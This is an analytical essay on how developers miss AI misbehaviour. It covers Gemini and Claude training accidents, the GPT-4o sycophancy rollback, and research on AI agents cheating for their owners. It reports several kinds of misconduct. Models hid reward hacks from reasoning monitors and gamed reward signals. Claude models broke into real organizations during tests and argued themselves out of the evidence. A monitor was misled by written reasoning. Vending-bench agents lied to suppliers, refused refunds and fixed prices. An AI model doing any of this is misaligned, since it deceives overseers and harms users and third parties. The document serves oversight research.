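Current AI models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa) described a training run in which Google had accidentally penalized the model for shortcuts mentioned in this reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

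Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

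Suppose the model committed 1,000 reward hacks on some set of tasks at the start, and the total also rose by 26%. The number it did not mention would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. A developer who tracked only the words would have concluded that cheating had more than halved, even though the total had risen.

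In a comparable run where the scorer could not see the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, though the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa cited the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

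In the passage Cheng quotes, Google describes analyzing an existing run but not how anyone first noticed that the penalty was reaching the reasoning. It is therefore hard to tell how long the error lasted, or whether anyone was pleased by the fall in hacking-related words in the meantime. A weak instrument is enough to explain how such an error could stay hidden. Google could see the effect because it also measured the solutions, which did not depend on what the model wrote about them.

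Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar accident. By spring 2026 the company had found that it had scored the models' written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs, which it works hard to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic traced the problem to several configuration errors in its training software.

Cheng also notes that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for such control did not yet exist.

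### Break-ins that stayed in the records for months

Anthropic took much longer than Sakana to discover its most serious mistake. Its Claude models broke into three real organizations during tests, and the break-ins went unnoticed in the test records from April 2026 until July. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. They were told they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

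Bad news from a competitor prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records on July 23. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had broken out of a sealed test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, an OpenAI agent entered one outside system because it held information related to the benchmark the agent was trying to solve. This was reward hacking with a real victim, but a developer who saw only the final score might have been pleased with it.

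The search took about a day, so the evidence was easy to find once somebody looked. Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterward, and it had paid too little attention to tests built by outside partners. The three incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs it searched. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of those six. Checking once, before each test began, whether the model's machine could reach the internet would have been much more effective.

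Limited attention is the best explanation for this delay, and there is little sign that benefit contributed to it. A high score makes a model look more capable, but Anthropic also uses these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, and no published evidence suggests that anyone saw a suspicious success and ignored it. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations by the end of July, and neither had noticed the break-in, even though it had only harmed them.

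The July search relied on AI agents to pick out the relevant records, and they overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff found this set in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models and was preparing to investigate. According to a September 9 assessment by Anthropic, the set contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. This was the oldest of the incidents and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The loan officers in Argentina also corrected their records when somebody else was about to read them, though they had probably known about the problems all along.

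Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, most of which had no particular connection to the incidents. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. It was far more thorough than the earlier search, but it still relied on Claude to judge the work of Claude models.

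### From an operational failure to a fault in the models

In its July 30 report, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and their written reasoning suggested they believed it. On this reading, the main remedy was to seal the tests properly.

By August 31, Anthropic had blamed the incidents on poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning about whether the systems they had reached were real, and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. The September assessment called these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It concluded that the incidents were more severe than similar behavior Anthropic had previously reported, but not a new kind of misalignment.

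The two accounts differ for each of the three models involved in the original incidents.

| Model | July account | September account |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Wrote that the target was real but continued | Almost never questioned whether it had permission, but attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it did not |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Wrote that it might be on the real internet, then argued itself out of this and continued | Continued in reruns even when researchers made the simulation less believable, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
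| Internal research model | Stopped without prompting once it concluded that the target was real | Continued in most reruns, so the original decision to stop may have been luck |

The July account relied heavily on what the models had written. For the September assessment, researchers also restarted the models from particular points in the records, often after changing the evidence, and observed what they did next. The change in the last row of the table shows why this matters. In July, Anthropic reported that its newest model had stopped on its own. The company found this somewhat encouraging but warned that three incidents were too few to establish a trend. Further runs gave much less reason for encouragement.

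The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to judge that the evidence came from a real system. They had no task to finish, a little like a manager reviewing profits without a bonus at stake. But the original model had also been told that there was no internet access, which gave it more reason to expect a simulation. That expectation is a less convincing explanation for the reruns, in which stronger evidence made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions.

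Anthropic's own July interpretation may also have been too favorable to the company. It put most of the blame on the test, and a company can seal a test more easily than it can retrain a model. Anthropic says it made the mistake because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and accepts that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. Haste explains the thin analysis better than it explains the reassuring conclusion, since Anthropic could have published the facts and left the cause open.

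The evidence against motivated reasoning at Anthropic is also fairly strong. The July report included many damaging details, such as Opus 4.7's decision to continue against a real company, and Anthropic itself published the less flattering account within six weeks. Its errors also didn't all favor the company. The first version of the September assessment said the internal research model had got into several neighboring systems, and Anthropic corrected the number to one the next day. The best explanation for the July reading seems to be that it relied on the models' written reasoning, which is weak evidence, though people may also have been less eager to question a convenient conclusion.

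The written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. When researchers ran the monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it classed them as harmless based on the model's statements that it was in a simulation. When they removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Société Générale's control staff made a similar mistake when they accepted Kerviel's explanations for his missing trades. But removing the reasoning would not always help, because the monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's break-in without that model's written account of the harm it had done. A developer could run such a monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises an alarm.

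### The October report and the outside investigation

The unintended actions in Anthropic's October 9 report were less serious. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

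In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police treated it as spam, and later called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Nobody at Anthropic gained from the false tip, so the delay probably reflects limited attention. Benefit is a more plausible explanation for silence about the cases where Claude worked around a fee, but the report does not establish that it played a part, since Anthropic withheld many details to protect the organizations involved.

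METR's investigation covers the four break-ins, under an initial eight-week agreement that METR and Anthropic can extend. Anthropic chose METR, much as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors, but it granted unusually wide access. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who can share confidential information with it. This access matters because an investigator given only the records Anthropic searched in July could not have found the January incident. Anthropic also published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident so that people it had not chosen could check its analysis.

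### Valid warnings that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic suspects that faults in its training tasks contributed to the break-ins. A model trained on a task that rewards cheating may learn to cheat, while the developer sees only that its scores are improving.

Anthropic's staff did sometimes question such improvements. In February 2026 they noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to get a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic threw away three days of training and changed the tasks. But the notes were easy to see, and staff might have taken longer to notice a model that got the same rewards without writing them.

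By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt its review process and asked the people responsible for each set of tasks to test and fix it. It flagged more than 10% of the task sets for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs.

Automated monitors had caught some of the faults, but human reviewers dismissed some valid warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in training longer than they should have been. This is an easy mistake when most warnings are false. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 tasks are faulty, and that a monitor flags 80% of the faulty tasks and 20% of the sound ones. It will flag 80 faulty tasks and 180 sound ones, so about seven in ten warnings will be false. A reviewer who has just dismissed several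 false alarms may not look closely at the next warning.

Overwork and imprecise monitors are therefore enough to explain the dismissals. Reviewers may also have preferred to keep tasks that colleagues had worked hard to build, or that seemed to be improving the model, but Anthropic has not published evidence on this. Comparing how often reviewers dismissed warnings about tasks with rising scores and tasks with flat scores would help test this. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings and trying to make the monitors more precise.

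Anthropic also tested how much damage faulty tasks can do by training a model on 80 sets of real training tasks that models had exploited in earlier runs or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face case, it carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's ordinary models never did.

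This is good evidence that reward hacking can lead to worse behavior elsewhere, but a model trained only on exploitable tasks is an extreme case. The evidence that such tasks caused the actual break-ins is weaker, and Anthropic found no single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in some ordinary training runs, usually in mild forms, such as a model arguing that the tests would not check a particular rule. If training had been rewarding this reasoning, we would expect it to become more common as training went on, but it did not.

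### Choosing the more usable model

Benefit probably had more influence on Anthropic's decision about which version of Mythos 5 to keep. The company had trained one version on early forms of tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only if it accepted failure. It had trained the other without those tasks and with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions.

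The second version did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic assumed customers would agree and chose it.

Anthropic now regards leaving out the boundary tasks as a mistake. In a later comparison, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 for severity of biased reasoning (on a scale from 1, the best, to 10), while a version with more boundary training averaged about 2.8. In a simulation based on the break-ins, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with about a third for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the simulation was designed to provoke bad behavior. The models were also correct when they concluded that the simulation was not real.

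The decision fits motivated reasoning in one respect. Anthropic had weak evidence that the boundary tasks made the model lazy and weak evidence that leaving them out made it less safe, and it acted on the first. It later concluded that the tasks were not particularly responsible for the laziness. The second version was also trained with the penalty for unnecessary questions, which may be the main reason employees liked it. Anthropic could have tested this by training a third version with both the penalty and the boundary tasks.

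But the choice was not obviously unreasonable at the time. Employees could easily see the difference in usability, while the tests that later revealed the difference in biased reasoning did not yet exist. Weak tests and self-interest probably worked together, since a company that wants to release a pleasant model has little reason to delay it over a safety difference its tests can barely detect.

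## The GPT-4o update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

Anthropic kept the version of Mythos 5 that its employees found more usable. About a year earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had also relied on people's approval when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update did well in tests, and the users who tried it first liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because the updated model flattered people too much.

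AI researchers call this sycophancy, which means excessively agreeing with, flattering or validating the user. A sycophantic model might drop a correct answer because the user objects. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also describes social sycophancy, where a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. A model that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you" contradicts the user but still says what the user would like to hear. Undeserved praise is a favorable anomaly, and the user who enjoys it is also the person best placed to question it.

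### Turning users' ratings into a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update went wrong. OpenAI's training scores combine several reward signals, which reflect qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and made changes involving the model's memory of past conversations and its use of newer data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

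An example with invented scores shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the flattering answer wins when

0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.8*w* > 0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*,

which means when *w* is above 0.4. A change that raised *w* from 0 to 0.25 would leave training in favor of candor. Two such changes would raise it to 0.5 and tip training toward flattery, though neither would have done so alone.

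*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suggested that sycophancy probably results when the person who asks a question also rates the answer. That person is both the beneficiary and the overseer.

### A launch despite the testers' doubts

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. Its A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users, did too. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that users preferred the responses of the new version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

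OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, and some of them said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and had created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if nobody raised the team's concerns in the formal review, but if the employees are right, OpenAI had a fairly specific warning.

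OpenAI considered holding the update back but launched it because users had responded well. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and complaints began at once. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

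The question about the café was a good test because the user already knew the answer and had nothing to gain from hearing the wrong one. Most ChatGPT users are in a worse position to judge because they ask about their own plans and work.

### How users' approval became evidence for the company

The update gave users pleasant answers and improved OpenAI's numbers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 OpenAI had come to treat the share of people returning daily or weekly as an important measure of success. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and says people return when ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but people also return when a chatbot makes them feel clever.

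OpenAI used approval from users both to train the model and to test it. Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattery, the flattery would have improved its results on these tests. The tests were therefore badly suited to catching this fault, though they could have caught many others.

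Users also lacked information that OpenAI had. Someone whose business plan ChatGPT calls brilliant can't easily tell whether it says this about everyone's plan. OpenAI could have compared the praise across many conversations, much as Duflo and colleagues could see false pollution readings in Gujarat only by looking at many reports together.

### Do people rate flattering answers more highly?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from Cheng and colleagues, who ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that one chatbot was instructed to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other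 to treat them as the opposite.

People who talked to the approving chatbot rated its responses 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again, by 0.61 points. They came away about one point more convinced that they had been in the right and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends.

The conflicts were ambiguous, so the approving chatbot may sometimes have been correct. In the other two experiments, people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They still rated the approving reply higher, by 0.64 points in one experiment and 0.90 in the other.

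A more serious limitation is that the study compared approval with condemnation, so people may simply have disliked a chatbot that called them immoral. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval.

Naveed and Fain (2026) did include an ordinary chatbot in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They created four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one told to be mildly sycophantic, and one told to be strongly sycophantic. They first measured how often each version gave the right answer after a user had repeatedly pushed a wrong one. The accurate version did so 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day workweek, with one of the versions. On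 five-point scales, the accurate version scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the ordinary version scored 4.41 and 4.26.

Participants' ratings of satisfaction, trust and respect did not differ significantly between the strongly sycophantic version and the ordinary one, although the sycophantic version gave way to pressure far more often. Their approval was therefore a poor guide to which chatbot would stand by a correct answer. But the participants were discussing opinions and had no chance to see the difference in accuracy. The accurate version may also have seemed colder, and the study did not separate the effect of its tone from the effect of its willingness to disagree.

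*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that people want as much flattery as possible. In the study, 1,510 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Before some decisions, they chatted with an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. The extra sycophancy made people find the conversations less useful and less enjoyable, and weaker evidence suggested that it also made them less keen to use the same chatbot again.

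Although the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, people who initially leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. They also became more accurate on questions with a right answer. Most of the 249 experts in a separate survey had expected AI advice to drive people further apart.

These results are consistent if people dislike criticism, enjoy about as much validation as chatbots already provide, and gain little or nothing from more. If so, it is somewhat surprising that HH did well in its A/B test. Perhaps users tired of its flattery after a few days, or the people who complained in public were unlike the average user.

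People may also prefer a chatbot for reasons other than the quality of its advice. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the others to say that their chosen chatbot understood them best, but not significantly more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company would therefore be wrong to treat such choices as evidence of better answers.

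### Approval before and after acting on the advice

Experiments last minutes, but bad advice may take weeks to do harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real conversations with Claude, the same kind of data that OpenAI had added to its training. They used an AI model to find conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, adopt values that were not their own or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 of a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations. But users gave a thumbs-up to moderate and severe cases more often than to conversations in general.

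Anthropic reports that this reversed when users seemed to have acted on the advice, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. But people who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated their conversations favorably. Madoff's clients were also satisfied while they believed their account statements. The pattern is only suggestive, because people who rate conversations may differ from other users and there were few cases where someone had clearly acted on the advice.

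If it holds, waiting longer before asking for a rating would help with advice people come to regret, but not with beliefs they never learn are false. This matters because OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the withdrawal, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Did OpenAI simply lack a test?

Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks people are too quick to see a motive in a training and measurement error. The checks OpenAI used to decide whether to launch a model did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of other measurements, most of them favorable, while a few colleagues had a bad feeling about the model. Engineers tend to trust what they can measure, and models often feel a little strange without being worse. Lambert also reports that people who train models' behavior at leading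 laboratories are not thinking about how to keep users coming back.

Other facts support this reading. When company leaders received odd emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, chief executive Sam Altman asked staff to look into it, which suggests he wanted to know what was happening. OpenAI also withdrew the update quickly and published a detailed account of its mistake.

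But OpenAI's lack of a test for sycophancy also needs explaining. Its guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. By early 2023, OpenAI had hired a firm to measure how often people used ChatGPT. A company may first build the measurements its business needs, without anyone deciding to ignore the others. The people who train models could then be entirely indifferent to daily use, as Lambert says, while the people who choose between versions see figures on usage but none on flattery.

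The missing test also can't fully explain the launch, because OpenAI knew about its testers' doubts and overruled them. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) considers this the biggest mistake. Overruling them could reflect motivated reasoning, or a general habit of trusting numbers over impressions. If OpenAI dropped updates that testers liked but users did not as readily as it launched HH, the habit would be enough to explain the decision. OpenAI has not published such a comparison, so weak measurements seem the best explanation for the miss, though the company's interests may have influenced what it measured.

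Benefit played a clearer role in OpenAI's next decision. The version it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, and Altman said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had been. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version to preserve its gains in math, science and coding. By then the company knew about the sycophancy and was weighing it against those gains.

### What OpenAI has changed since

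OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The promise to let behavior problems block a launch is the most relevant, because it would have given the testers' doubts a formal role in the April launch decision.

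In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusions, and psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health issues. Some users complained that it was colder. In October, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange" over competition. An accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and customers could now choose among personalities, including "candid" and "friendly". The pressure that had favored HH therefore remained, although OpenAI now had better reason to watch for its effects.

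Sycophancy persists in OpenAI's models. Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini, without special instructions, agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of questions where a neutral model would agree about 50% of the time. They tested the bare model, so ChatGPT may behave differently. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 models from 17 companies and found no sign that newer ones were more sycophantic, which suggests that competition has not been making the problem steadily worse.

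OpenAI could also ask users to rate how sycophantic a model is, which a thumbs-up button doesn't measure. When people rated chatbots this way in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), the scores for highly and less sycophantic chatbots differed by more than two standard deviations. People can apparently recognize flattery when asked about it, but recognizing it may not protect them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw a flattering chatbot without reducing its effect on them. Users' ratings would therefore be more useful to OpenAI, which can change the model, than to the users themselves.

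## AI agents that earn money for their owners by breaking rules

An AI agent can do something wrong that benefits its owner and harms someone else, such as a supplier, a customer or the public. The owner is then best placed to notice but has the least reason to object, and the victims may not know that anything happened. Flattery differs because it mostly harms the person who enjoys it, who may eventually notice and complain.

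### Asking for profit instead of a lie

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more readily through a machine than when they report for themselves. It used the die-roll task, in which people see a die roll and report the number, and paid them one US cent for each point reported, whether or not the report was true. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, for which honest reports earned 35 cents in total and reporting all sixes earned 60.

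In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote rules stating which number to report for each possible roll, so anyone who wanted to cheat had to spell out the lie. Others trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated, or always six. The rest set the program's goal on a seven-position dial, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

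About 95% of people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules, 50% of those who chose examples and 15% of those who set a goal. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who delegated were almost the same.

The 15% honesty rate probably overstates the effect. Only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, so about 14% of people would have counted as honest if everyone had set the dial at random. Some people may have chosen a middle position more because they disliked extremes than because they wanted to cheat. However, the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues measured how high the reported rolls were instead of how many people were completely honest. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that goal setting encouraged dishonesty, but not that it made five in six people cheat.

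The participants probably knew what the program would do. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group to predict its behavior after training on each set of examples, the most common answers were correct. This differs from willful blindness, in which people avoid learning a fact. The participants only had to avoid giving an explicit order, which Köbis and colleagues think makes cheating feel less wrong. In a later experiment, people wrote instructions in ordinary language. One participant told the machine to do what it thought was right but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad", according to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025).

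Owners can also get dishonest results by choosing an agent with good past results. In a supplementary study, people who saw agents' past die-roll reports before picking one preferred dishonest agents, and chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people. A company that buys the AI agent with the highest profits might also choose a dishonest one without realizing it.

### Machines that did as they were told

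Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions for both a human agent and a machine. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. The researchers found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than human agents.

GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. By contrast, many human agents refused and reported honestly, even though they would have earned more by complying.

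In a tax experiment, cheating also hurt a third party. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and owed a 35% tax on it, which went to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60% of the requests to declare nothing. Human agents complied with about 25% to 40% of comparable requests across the die-roll and tax experiments. This time, people also asked machines to cheat slightly more than human agents, wanting machines to declare 82.9% of income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

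These models are several generations old, so the compliance rates are a poor guide to current ones. The results for warnings may be a better guide. Three of the four models still mostly cheated on the die rolls after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. The most effective warning was a flat ban on misreporting the rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions. An owner who would quietly welcome the extra money has little reason to write such a ban. A developer could add one automatically, but would have to foresee each kind of cheating.

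### A vending business judged by its bank balance

In other tests, AI agents have cheated without anyone asking them to. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. For a simulated year, the model finds suppliers, negotiates by e-mail, sets prices and handles complaints. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the company tells the model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end. In a competitive version, called the arena, several models run machines at the same location and can e-mail each other.

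In runs that Andon Labs published in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 made money by fixing prices with its rivals, lying to suppliers and lying to customers about refunds, according to Inc. Futurism reported that its cartel raised the price of bottled water to $3.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a more complicated scheme from July. Three models were each buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it to management. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol complained to management and demanded a penalty.

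Lies to suppliers were common too. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00. The supplier matched the invented price.

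The table shows some models' average balances when they ran a machine alone, alongside the conduct that Andon Labs observed. Some of that conduct occurred in the arena.

| Model | Average balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes; proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games; ignored refund requests |
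| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments; refused most refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a minimum price and undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected collusion about 30 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Fixed prices; lied to suppliers and to customers about refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers; never agreed to fix prices |

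### Did the misconduct pay?

Some of the rule-breaking clearly raised profits. The invented soda price cut what Opus 5.5 had been paying by about a quarter. Refusing refunds was worth much less. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds over six arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. The difference is about $108 per game, or around 1% of what Opus 5 made in a typical solo year.

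Across models, misconduct and profit were not closely related. Of the eight models in the table, the two with the least misconduct finished first and last. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), an early version of Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price fixing in five arena games, yet it finished behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 misbehaved less than earlier Claude models and also earned less, but the lower earnings may not be due to its honesty. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes many ordinary business mistakes. The model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as its predecessor, accepted prices about twice as high, and often left its machine mostly empty. Similarly, Opus 5.5 stopped forming cartels and made less money than Opus 5, but the drop appeared in solo runs, where cartels were impossible.

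Differences in business skill between models could therefore hide a benefit of cheating. A better test would run the same model many times with and without a rule against lying, price fixing and withholding refunds, and compare the balances. If the rule barely reduced the balances, an owner would have little financial reason to leave it out.

The total also doesn't show who paid for the profits. A refused refund costs a customer money, and an invented quote costs a supplier money. Breaking a price-fixing agreement hurts the other members but gives customers cheaper drinks. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. That makes Opus 5 a less reliable partner, but customers were probably better off as a result.

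### What a simulation can show

These tests show that models from several developers will lie or collude when profit is the only measure of success and nothing stops them. We can't tell from the tests how often the same models would do so in a real business.

These tests are hard to interpret, partly because the models often detect that they are in a simulation. In an early run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". A model might behave worse in a test because no real person gets hurt, or better because it expects someone to be checking. When Opus 4.8 rejected a bad action, its reasoning usually mentioned possible punishment, not ethics.

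An agent's awareness that it is being tested can also distort its business results. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the test and remembered reading the paper about it. The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices, and it finished twelfth.

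Simulated profits don't easily carry over to real businesses. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has AI models start real businesses with real money. All 15 businesses it lists have lost money, and only five have made a sale.

A weaker objection is that the pressure on the agents was artificial. An online profile of the company, *Andon Labs*, notes that the arena instructions for one Claude model threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. Management answered every report with the same automatic message and never intervened. Few real companies would write such instructions, but many set profit targets and ignore internal complaints.

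The simulation is still useful as a check on the developer's own tests. According to TechFeed, Anthropic released Opus 5 days before Andon Labs published its results, and reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. Both findings can be true, since the tests differ and the model may deceive mainly when money is at stake. An owner who read only the developer's figures would have had no reason to expect invented quotes.

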